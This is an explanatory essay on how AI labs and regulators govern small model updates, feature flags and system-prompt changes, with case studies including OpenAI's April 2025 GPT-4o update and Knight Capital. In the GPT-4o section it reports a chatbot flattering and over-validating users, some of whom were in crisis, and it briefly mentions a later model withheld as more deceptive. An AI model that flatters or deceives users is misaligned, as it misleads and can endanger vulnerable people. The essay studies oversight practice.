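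The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Staff first ran preliminary tests to help judge whether the full assessment was necessary, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one at their discretion. Anthropic explained that the earlier three-month testing interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

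Because the invented lab releases updates monthly, the three-month rule would lead to a test after the third update, when the score was 61% and anyone who plotted the trend would expect trouble soon. Under the six-month rule, the next full assessment would come a month after the fifth update reached users, unless the compute trigger came first. Anthropic's reason for the change was fair, since a hurried test can miss a capability, but the longer interval gives small changes more time to accumulate.

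In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. A regular report can cover every change since the last one, including changes too small to merit their own report. But it may be published after users already have the updates, in which case it informs the decision to keep them available or withdraw them.

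In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version replaced these fixed intervals with regular "early warning" tests. Each test has an alert threshold, set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. In the invented example, an alert threshold of 60% would have flagged the third update.

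The September 2025 version dealt with updates more directly. Google DeepMind would assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assess a later version if it had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This rule has the same gap as OpenAI's clause, because someone must already have measured the later version's performance to know whether the increase is material. The alert thresholds reduce the problem if staff run the early warning tests often enough to keep up with releases.

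Scheduling safety reviews by date is a crude method. The lab has to test models that have barely changed, and several weeks of rapid change can go unreviewed. But fixed dates make ownership much clearer, because a review doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a problem first, and if a review is missed, it is easy to establish whose job it was.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

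The Act does not define "substantial modification". It requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Each company therefore sets its own criteria, but because it must publish them, the state or a journalist can compare them with what the company did.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains no test for a "substantially modified" model under that name. The closest equivalent is a list of reasons for updating a model report, which OpenAI applies to models "subject to the EU AI Act". The company may use the same list in California, but it has not said so in the framework, so an outsider would have little basis for arguing that a particular update should have had a transparency report.

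The Act adds up the computing used across updates when determining which models it covers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A series of small updates could therefore turn a model into a frontier model. This rule does not determine when a model that is already covered needs a new report.

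The EU's Code of Practice goes further than California, which mainly requires disclosure and allows companies to publish at release. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, such as further post-training, access to new tools, or more computation for each answer. If the cause is a deliberate change by the company, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it puts the changed model on the market.

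For its most capable models, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exemptions. OpenAI describes this as deciding every six months whether an update is necessary. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The exemption for a planned release could apply often at a lab that releases models monthly. It does little harm if the next model arrives on time with its own report, but more if the launch is delayed.

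The code defines "similarly safe or safer" fairly strictly. The company compares the new model with a reference model that has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause large-scale harm. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and there must be no other known difference that would be expected to raise it.

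This legal test handles accumulated changes best because its reference is fixed. In the invented example, the first update's seven-point increase might qualify as minor. The lab could not use that update as the reference for the second, because it never had a full assessment. The lab would have to compare all five updates with the original 40%, and by the third or fourth, the increase would be hard to call minor. The test still depends on the lab to choose sensible benchmarks and judge honestly what "minor" means.

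The code also provides for lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life. These could resolve the circularity in OpenAI's framework, because a short automated test on each updated model would show whether it needed a full assessment. OpenAI calls these "light touch" evaluations and lists the release of an updated model as one possible occasion for them, but says only that it "may from time to time" conduct them. The public wording therefore allows OpenAI to release an update without a light evaluation, though the fuller framework it keeps for regulators may be stricter.

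### Three disputed releases

Companies and outsiders have already disagreed about whether a release needed a formal safety review. In June 2024, the New York Times reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about a 2022 test in India. Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine there, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get approval from the safety board the two companies shared.

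Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said Bing had run "small flights" that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It confirmed that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, and said they received approval later. The public record does not show why they ran without prior review. Staff may have thought a small live test was not a release and needed no approval, in which case the rule for deciding what needs review was either faulty or misunderstood. Or they may have known the test needed approval and bypassed the process.

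OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card on April 14, 2025, one day before the date on version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than OpenAI's o3.

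Whether this reply holds again depends on which model GPT-4.1 is compared with. It was no advance over o3, the strongest model the company had released. But many developers would have compared it with GPT-4o, which it was likely to replace in their products, and OpenAI promoted it as a clear improvement on that model. The comparison with o3 is reasonable if the concern is whether AI has gained a dangerous new ability, while the comparison with GPT-4o is more useful to someone whose product is about to switch models. The missing system card also meant that outsiders could not read the results of any internal review, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped one.

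Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025, and opened it to users of the free Gemini app within days. The company published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days after the release, on April 16. Before then, Google had said that it considered the release experimental, that it had already done safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments.

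"Experimental" describes how finished a company thinks its product is, with little indication of how many people will use it or what could happen to them. Even an accurate label can be a poor reason to delay publishing safety results, especially when the team that wants to launch the product also picks the label.

### Safety reports for smaller updates

OpenAI has since closed much of the gap in disclosure. In October 2025 it published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, about an update meant to help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. The update was not a frontier launch, so under the reasoning OpenAI had applied to GPT-4.1, it might have had no card. However, users received the update on October 3, and the addendum did not appear until October 27. That December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* covered GPT-5.2 and described the approach to safety as largely the same as for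 earlier versions in the series.

By the autumn of 2026 such reports were routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety report for one month's update to two existing models, with tests of mental health conversations, hallucination, deception and obedience to restrictions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on October 26 and covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published four days later, covers a model specialised in the life sciences and includes tests in all three of the Preparedness Framework's categories. The GPT-6.2 card in November was the fourth report in six weeks.

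The company also revises existing cards. According to the change log in the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on September 22. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI was already offering the model in a different form when it was less than four weeks old. Section 3.2 covers such a change only if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and OpenAI described dots as built on existing capabilities. That description would support a decision that the change needed no new formal review, but the change log does not record whether anyone made that decision.

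A published card is good evidence that somebody tested an update but weaker evidence of a formal review, because a company can test a model and publish the scores without the advisory group considering them. Comparing each update with a recent version is the natural way to show what the update did, but a series of such reports could each describe a small, acceptable change without anyone assessing their combined effect. The October 2025 addendum, for example, compared the new version with one from August 15, less than two months older.

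All these documents cover updates that OpenAI chose to name or announce. Outsiders have no list of its other updates, so they cannot work out what share of all updates gets a safety report, or whether that share is growing.

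## Changes that pass separately and fail together

A formal review under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and this sycophancy is not among the capabilities the framework tracks. The ordinary checks for any ChatGPT update could have stopped it. OpenAI has published an account of how those checks went, as has the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

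### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

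*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the final version. Engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, choosing by users' approval will tend to pick one of the most flattering, even if the typical candidate is fine.

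HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the test results, but it is unclear whether the people who approved the launch overrode a specific warning or a vague one.

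The testers were uneasy, but offline evaluations generally looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away that the model praised everything. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.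 It published the longer account on May 2.

The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

Company leaders had also received some warning about the March behaviour. That month Altman and others got strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, and Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not tie the cases to particular versions, but HH was in use for less than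 a week, so it is unlikely to account for most of them.

### Who could have stopped the update

The engineers behind each change knew how it had performed in tests and could presumably have withdrawn it, but they had no particular reason to know how it would behave alongside the others. Someone else controlled the weight of the new rating signal, probably the most important setting, but had little information about its effect because there was no test for sycophancy. Neither published account describes anyone whose job was to predict what the changes would do together.

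The missing test is stronger evidence of a gap in ownership. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some of its researchers worked on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the deployment process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that staff had already started on tests for sycophancy, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. So people at OpenAI knew about the risk and could test for it, yet the company launched five major updates to GPT-4o without such a test. Perhaps someone was responsible for closing the gap and gave it a low priority, but we would also expect this outcome if nobody was responsible for checking what the launch tests left out.

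The Model Behavior team had the information but apparently lacked the authority to act on it. The testers could object but not hold the release, because problems with a model's personality did not block launches at the time. They resemble the tester in the invented medical chatbot case, although there is no sign that anyone blamed them afterwards.

The launch was an explicit decision. OpenAI says it weighed the testers' reaction against the data and went with the data. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but the reporters do not say he made the final choice, and OpenAI writes "we". Whoever made it had the authority to refuse and knew at least that some testers were uneasy. The decision seems to have had an owner who chose badly. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated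 evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is a fair criticism of the final decision, though a sycophancy test might have made the decision easy.

Nobody seems to have doubted who could withdraw the update, since staff changed the prompt on a Sunday night and started the rollback the next day. Choosing to restore GG was also a safety decision, though a less obvious one. Someone judged that GG's gains in maths and coding were worth keeping despite its manner, and OpenAI did not discuss that judgement in either of its explanations. Only the company, and no individual, answered publicly for the episode.

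### Why testing each change is not enough

Suppose a training process adds up several reward signals, and the main one, which discourages flattery, carries 60 out of 100 points of weight. Three teams each propose a new signal worth 20 points. Adding one reduces the main signal's share to 60 out of 120, or 50%. Adding two reduces it to 43%, and adding all three reduces it to 37.5%. If the model starts flattering people when the share falls below 40%, each change will pass its test alone, and so will every pair, but all three together will fail.

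Each team can then truthfully report that its change was safe when tested. But removing any one of the three changes would have prevented the fault, so each team contributed to it equally. We therefore can't single out one team as the cause, but we might be able to identify who was responsible for the combined effect of the changes.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of changes. Ten changes form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, and no lab will test all of them before a monthly update.

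These figures usually overstate the problem, because a lab that releases one combined model has only one combination to test for safety. OpenAI tested the combined version of GPT-4o. The other combinations matter when a lab wants to know which change caused a fault, and it can start by testing ten extra versions, each with one change removed. They matter more when users receive different mixtures of changes, which can happen when several product changes overlap, as they later did at Anthropic.

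The GPT-4o changes also may not have been harmless individually. Staff had found each change beneficial on tests that did not measure sycophancy, so the rating signal might have failed a sycophancy test by itself. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH reached a simpler diagnosis, that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked. If that is the whole explanation, one bad change got through because nobody was measuring sycophancy, and bundling it with others mainly made the cause harder to find.

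Changes can also combine over time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a lighter example. The company had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward signal that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions. Later training probably spread it further, because staff used model-written answers as examples for the next round.

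After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming. OpenAI began to look for the cause only after GPT-5.4, and had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found it. The problem had not shown up as a drop in any test score. The cause was a reward for one optional personality, and the people who approved it had in effect changed the default behaviour of later models. A review limited to users of that personality would have missed this. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a habit of reassuring people who should see a doctor could spread the same way.

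### OpenAI's promised reforms

In its May 2, 2025 account, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, and would act on testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, offer some users an optional early testing phase, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

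Sycophancy tests came fairly soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model that replaced it (lower is better). OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement may partly come from training on the measure. Early measurements from live use are more persuasive, with sycophancy 69% less common for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new sets of test conversations.

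OpenAI has also become more open about safety declines. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a March 2026 update to the everyday model, reports that the new version did worse than its predecessor on sexual content and self-harm. The card includes a test of emotional reliance but no sycophancy score, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI still runs the sycophancy test before each launch.

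OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its release. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) links the decision to poor results on two evaluations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had described a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

However, GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests with measurable results. The harder promise was to stop a launch when the numbers look good but experienced testers are uneasy, as they were in April 2025. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI doing that. OpenAI also hasn't published a record of who approves model behaviour for each launch. The reform may have closed much of the gap if it gave that job to a particular person, but if "we" still approve model behaviour, it remains unclear who owns the decision.

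The pressure that favoured HH also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Declines too small to notice

A fault as obvious as HH's flattery is relatively easy to reverse. Small declines can build up unnoticed, as the small gains do in the invented hacking scores, and random test error makes such declines even harder to see.

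Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions and a model passes about 90% of them. The standard error of the score, its typical random error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the difference between two versions has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.3 points. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 2.6 points here. A real decline of one point will therefore fail to reach significance roughly eight times out of nine.

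Five one-point declines would take the model from 90% to 85%, more than three standard errors below the original, though each step would probably look unremarkable. Detecting just one of these declines four times out of five would require a test of nearly 15,000 questions.

A lab can do somewhat better by giving both versions the same questions and counting only those where their results differ. If the new version fails 15 questions that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one failed, the decline is barely statistically significant. If those numbers are 30 and 20, the net loss is still ten questions, but it is not significant. This comparison therefore helps most when an update changes few answers.

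OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, published in May 2026, gives scores for four versions of the everyday model on deliberately difficult conversations. Each score is the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Type of content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Total change (points) | Last step significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | +1.3 | No |
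| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 | +5.0 | No |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 | −5.7 | No |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 | −9.6 | No |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | +4.2 | No |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 | −14.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 | −12.6 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 | −11.4 | No |

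Scores on sexual content involving minors fell with every release from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, by 11.4 points in total. If the runs are treated as independent, a fall that large would be significant on a test with only about 70 conversations. But OpenAI tested only the step from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 for significance. The 3.5-point fall in that step was not significant, so OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as comparable to GPT-5.3 in this category. In August 2025, it had attributed an earlier fall in the same category, from GPT-4o to the main GPT-5 model, to "natural noise".

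OpenAI does not give the size of these tests, but the extremism scores let us estimate an upper limit for one of them. GPT-5.3 passed every conversation, and under OpenAI's paired significance test, six failures by GPT-5.5 would have been significant. The difference was not significant, so GPT-5.5 failed at most five. Given its score, the test had fewer than 90 conversations if each counted once. A non-significant result on a test that small is weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

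The table is limited evidence. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT users, and it applies extra protection against sexual content. The size of the fall is better evidence than its regularity, because a steady fall across four versions would happen by luck about once in 24 times, and with eight categories there is nearly a 30% chance that at least one would show it.

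Repeating a measurement can also give a different result. In the GPT-5.3 card, GPT-5.3 scored 78.1% on graphic violence and GPT-5.2 scored 85.2%. Two months later, GPT-5.3 scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2 on what OpenAI described as the same evaluation under a new name.

The reference point can also move. GPT-5.1 scored 65.6% on nonviolent illicit behaviour in the GPT-5.3 card but 90.7% in the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI says it continually revises its models and compares each new one with the latest versions of the older ones. The model, the test or the grading could have changed between the cards. To measure drift, a lab therefore has to keep an unaltered copy of an old version and run it and the new version on the same test. It also needs someone whose job includes reviewing the total change across releases, because a team judged on its latest update has little reason to check earlier ones.

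### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how organisations come to accept a degraded state as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences. She developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for raised the risk of failure, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of model performance, applies Vaughan's idea and other lessons from disasters to AI.

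GG is the closest parallel in the GPT-4o case. Users had already found the March version too flattering, and some were writing strange emails to the company's leaders, yet OpenAI returned to it when HH turned out worse. Sexual content is a milder parallel. In March 2026, GPT-5.3 scored lower in this area than its predecessors. OpenAI relied on extra safeguards in ChatGPT and wrote that what it learned would inform future releases. The next version scored lower still, and OpenAI again pointed to the extra safeguards.

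Kroll and colleagues also argue that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. In their account of Chernobyl, engineers had made apparently insignificant changes to the reactor's control rods and kept inadequate records. They attribute the accident to interactions between parts that were working as designed. Separately tested training changes are a fairly good parallel, and their records can be poor too. Software tools save every version of the code automatically, but teams often record the reasons for a change only in scattered documents.

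Their point about dissent applies directly to the Model Behavior team. They argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Their example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large websites running. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and when a service exceeds that amount, they pause new launches. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. A lab could set a similar limit on the total decline in a safety score since a fixed version, which would catch the five one-point losses that separate comparisons miss.

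The analogy with Challenger has limits. Deviance becomes normal when people see a problem and get used to it, but a one-point decline within a 1.3-point error may not be visible. OpenAI's testers had a feeling about tone rather than a temperature limit they could point to, as the shuttle engineers had. OpenAI could also withdraw HH within days, an advantage of releasing software in small steps that helps only if someone notices the harm. Kroll and colleagues draw most of their cases from outside AI and chose organisations that had suffered disasters, though many others must have tolerated small problems for years without one.

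The Challenger launch also had people with clear authority over it, and they heard the warnings. So deviance can become normal even when someone owns the decision. A single executive who approved every chatbot update, but compared each one only with the one before, could accept the same five declines as a company with nobody in charge.

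## Feature flags, system prompts and default settings

Staff can change what a chatbot does without changing the model, by turning a feature on or off, editing the system prompt or choosing a different default setting. Such a change can take minutes, and the people who make it may not think of it as a release. An executive who approved every new version of the model would still miss many of the changes that users notice.

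AI companies publish little about how they control changes to feature flags, system prompts and default settings. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software engineering, where researchers have studied feature flags for about a decade, and from a few incidents that a company or regulator has explained in detail.

### How a flag separates installing code from releasing it

Without flags, users get a new feature when the company installs the code for it. With a flag, an engineer keeps the old code alongside the new and adds a condition that runs the new code only if the flag is on. The company can install both with the flag off, and users will notice no change. Someone can turn the flag on weeks later, and the feature will appear without another installation.

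The software checks the flag each time it handles a request, so the result can depend on which user sent it. Hodgson (2017) sorts flags by purpose in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*. Release flags hide unfinished work, and he thinks they should generally last no more than a week or two. Experiment flags assign users to the versions in an A/B test. Ops flags let operators quickly turn off a troublesome feature, and a few remain for years as "kill switches". Permission flags give a feature to particular users, such as paying customers.

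Different staff usually control each kind of flag. arc42's *feature toggles*, a reference page for software architects, assigns release flags to engineering, experiment flags to product or data staff, ops flags to operations and permission flags to product. Because the page gives general software advice, it doesn't assign any flags to a safety team, and an AI lab that copied the arrangement would have to add a safety team to it.

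Meinicke, Wong and colleagues argue that feature flags and configuration options (settings) are technically similar but have fundamentally different purposes. Developers use flags while they build and release a feature, and ideally remove them afterwards. Users choose among configuration options, which can be permanent. But the company chooses the default, and if most users never change it, that choice largely determines how the product behaves. A system prompt can affect the product's behavior just as widely.

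Suppose a lab's launch committee approves a new version of a medical chatbot in March. The version includes a function that suggests changes to a patient's dose, but a feature flag keeps it off because the tests are unfinished. In May a product manager turns it on for everyone. The committee had already approved the code, and nobody installed anything in May, so there was no launch for it to review. Formal review might not catch the change either, since bad advice about doses, for example, is not one of the dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. Whether anyone owned the May decision depends on who was allowed to turn the function on and what they had to know first.

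### How developers manage and retire flags

*Feature toggles* (Rahman, Querel and colleagues, 2016) studied several years of Google Chrome releases. The number of flags rose steadily, except for a dip when Chrome's developers ran a clean-up campaign, according to the summary in *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021). Half the flags lasted more than 12 releases. Even among release flags, which are supposed to be short-lived, 53% lasted more than 10.

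Google kept a spreadsheet of Chrome's flags with the owner and status of each. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, found that the spreadsheet had changed only three times in 2018 and three in 2019, though they thought the developers might have moved to another tool. They also surveyed practitioners and got 20 responses from at least 17 companies. Fourteen respondents said people other than the developers could change flags, an arrangement meant to prevent bottlenecks. Instagram, for example, had given access to product managers and the sales team. Twelve respondents kept a log of changes, but only seven documented details such as a flag's owner.

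The survey is small, and the companies' own articles and talks give a better impression, since 25 of the 38 describe some such documentation. Still, the survey suggests that some companies let many people flip a flag without recording who is responsible for it. Wide access makes sense for turning a feature off, because a single person with permission may be unavailable when it's needed. It is harder to defend for turning on a feature that testers have not finished checking, and the same permission may allow both. A log will show who flipped the flag, but not whether that person had seen the test results.

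Cleaning up feature flags was the least common kind of practice in the survey. One practitioner described clients whose clean-up task stayed for about six months at the top of the list for the next sprint (a fixed work period, usually one to four weeks). Some teams set an expiry date for flags. Only one of the 20 respondents used the strictest version, a "time bomb", which makes a test fail or stops the application from starting if the flag is still there after its date.

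Later studies are more encouraging about flag removal. Hoyos and colleagues found that developers removed 75% of flag components within 49 weeks in 12 open-source Python projects, though some long-lived components were meant to be temporary. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the complete flag histories of two larger open-source projects: Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, and GitLab, a platform for building software.

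| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 (74%) | 3,038 (88%) |
| Flags still active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median life of a flag | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any ever removed | 8 | 25 |

GitLab releases monthly and Kubernetes roughly quarterly, yet GitLab's developers removed a larger share of their flags and did it sooner. Flags lasted around six release cycles in both projects. This is some evidence that frequent releases don't make people careless about cleaning up. However, GitLab adds so many flags that it still has more than Kubernetes.

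Tërnava writes that, months after a developer adds a flag, often "nobody remembers why it exists or who owns it". The study measured how long flags lasted, not what anyone remembered, so this is an explanation for the pattern rather than a finding. Kubernetes guards against the problem by letting developers record a flag's owner and the version in which it should be removed in the flag's definition, so anyone who opens the file can see whom to ask.

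### A million versions of one product

Each independent on-off flag doubles the number of possible versions of a product, so 20 flags allow 1,048,576 versions. Testing each of those for one minute would take about two years. For GitLab's 403 flags, the number of combinations has 122 digits.

Most of these combinations will never reach a user, and most flags are unrelated. Hoyos and colleagues cite Rally Software, whose engineers found that their flags rarely overlapped, and Hodgson, who advises testing only the combinations a team expects to use. Testers can also sample combinations efficiently. With 20 flags, eight well-chosen combinations cover every pair of flags in all four of its on-off states. But eight tests can miss a fault that needs three particular flags to be on, as in the invented example of reward signals that were harmless in pairs but caused flattery together. *Discovering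 Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022) addresses flags that depend on each other but are far apart in the code, where the connection can go unnoticed and could cause serious bugs.

Flags can also vary between users. If each of 20 flags were on for a random half of a product's million users, nearly four in ten users would have a combination that nobody else had. Even if every flag had a careful owner, no one would have tested, or even seen, the exact product those users had.

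A chatbot's instructions are probably harder to separate than flags in ordinary code. An engineer can search the code for every place that checks a flag, but a sentence in a system prompt could affect any answer, and its effect may depend on the sentences around it. This is an inference from how language models work, though one of Anthropic's three changes in 2026 is an example.

### Knight Capital and the reused flag

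The best-documented failure involving a feature flag happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The account that follows comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

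Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent out smaller orders until it had bought or sold the full amount. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm while nobody used it.

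In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on August 1. The developers reused the flag that had once activated an old function, Power Peg, which they intended to delete at the same time. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

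The flag now triggered the new function on seven servers, but it still triggered Power Peg on the eighth. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. The faulty function processed only 212 customer orders, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Diffusion of responsibility may explain this, since the messages went to a group, but a simpler explanation is that nobody had the job of reading them.

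Knight's attempt to roll back the release made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which left the old Power Peg code there to respond to the same flag. A rollback is safe only if everything the earlier version depends on is also restored to its earlier state. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

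Knight's chief executive was formally responsible and, five months earlier, had signed the annual certificate that the market access rule requires. The chief executive believed that it certified the firm's risk controls, but because of an unnoticed drafting error, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind the certificate had not considered whether the router could malfunction or whether unused code on the servers needed controls. The chief executive therefore had the authority and the duty to answer, but lacked the information. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under that rule.

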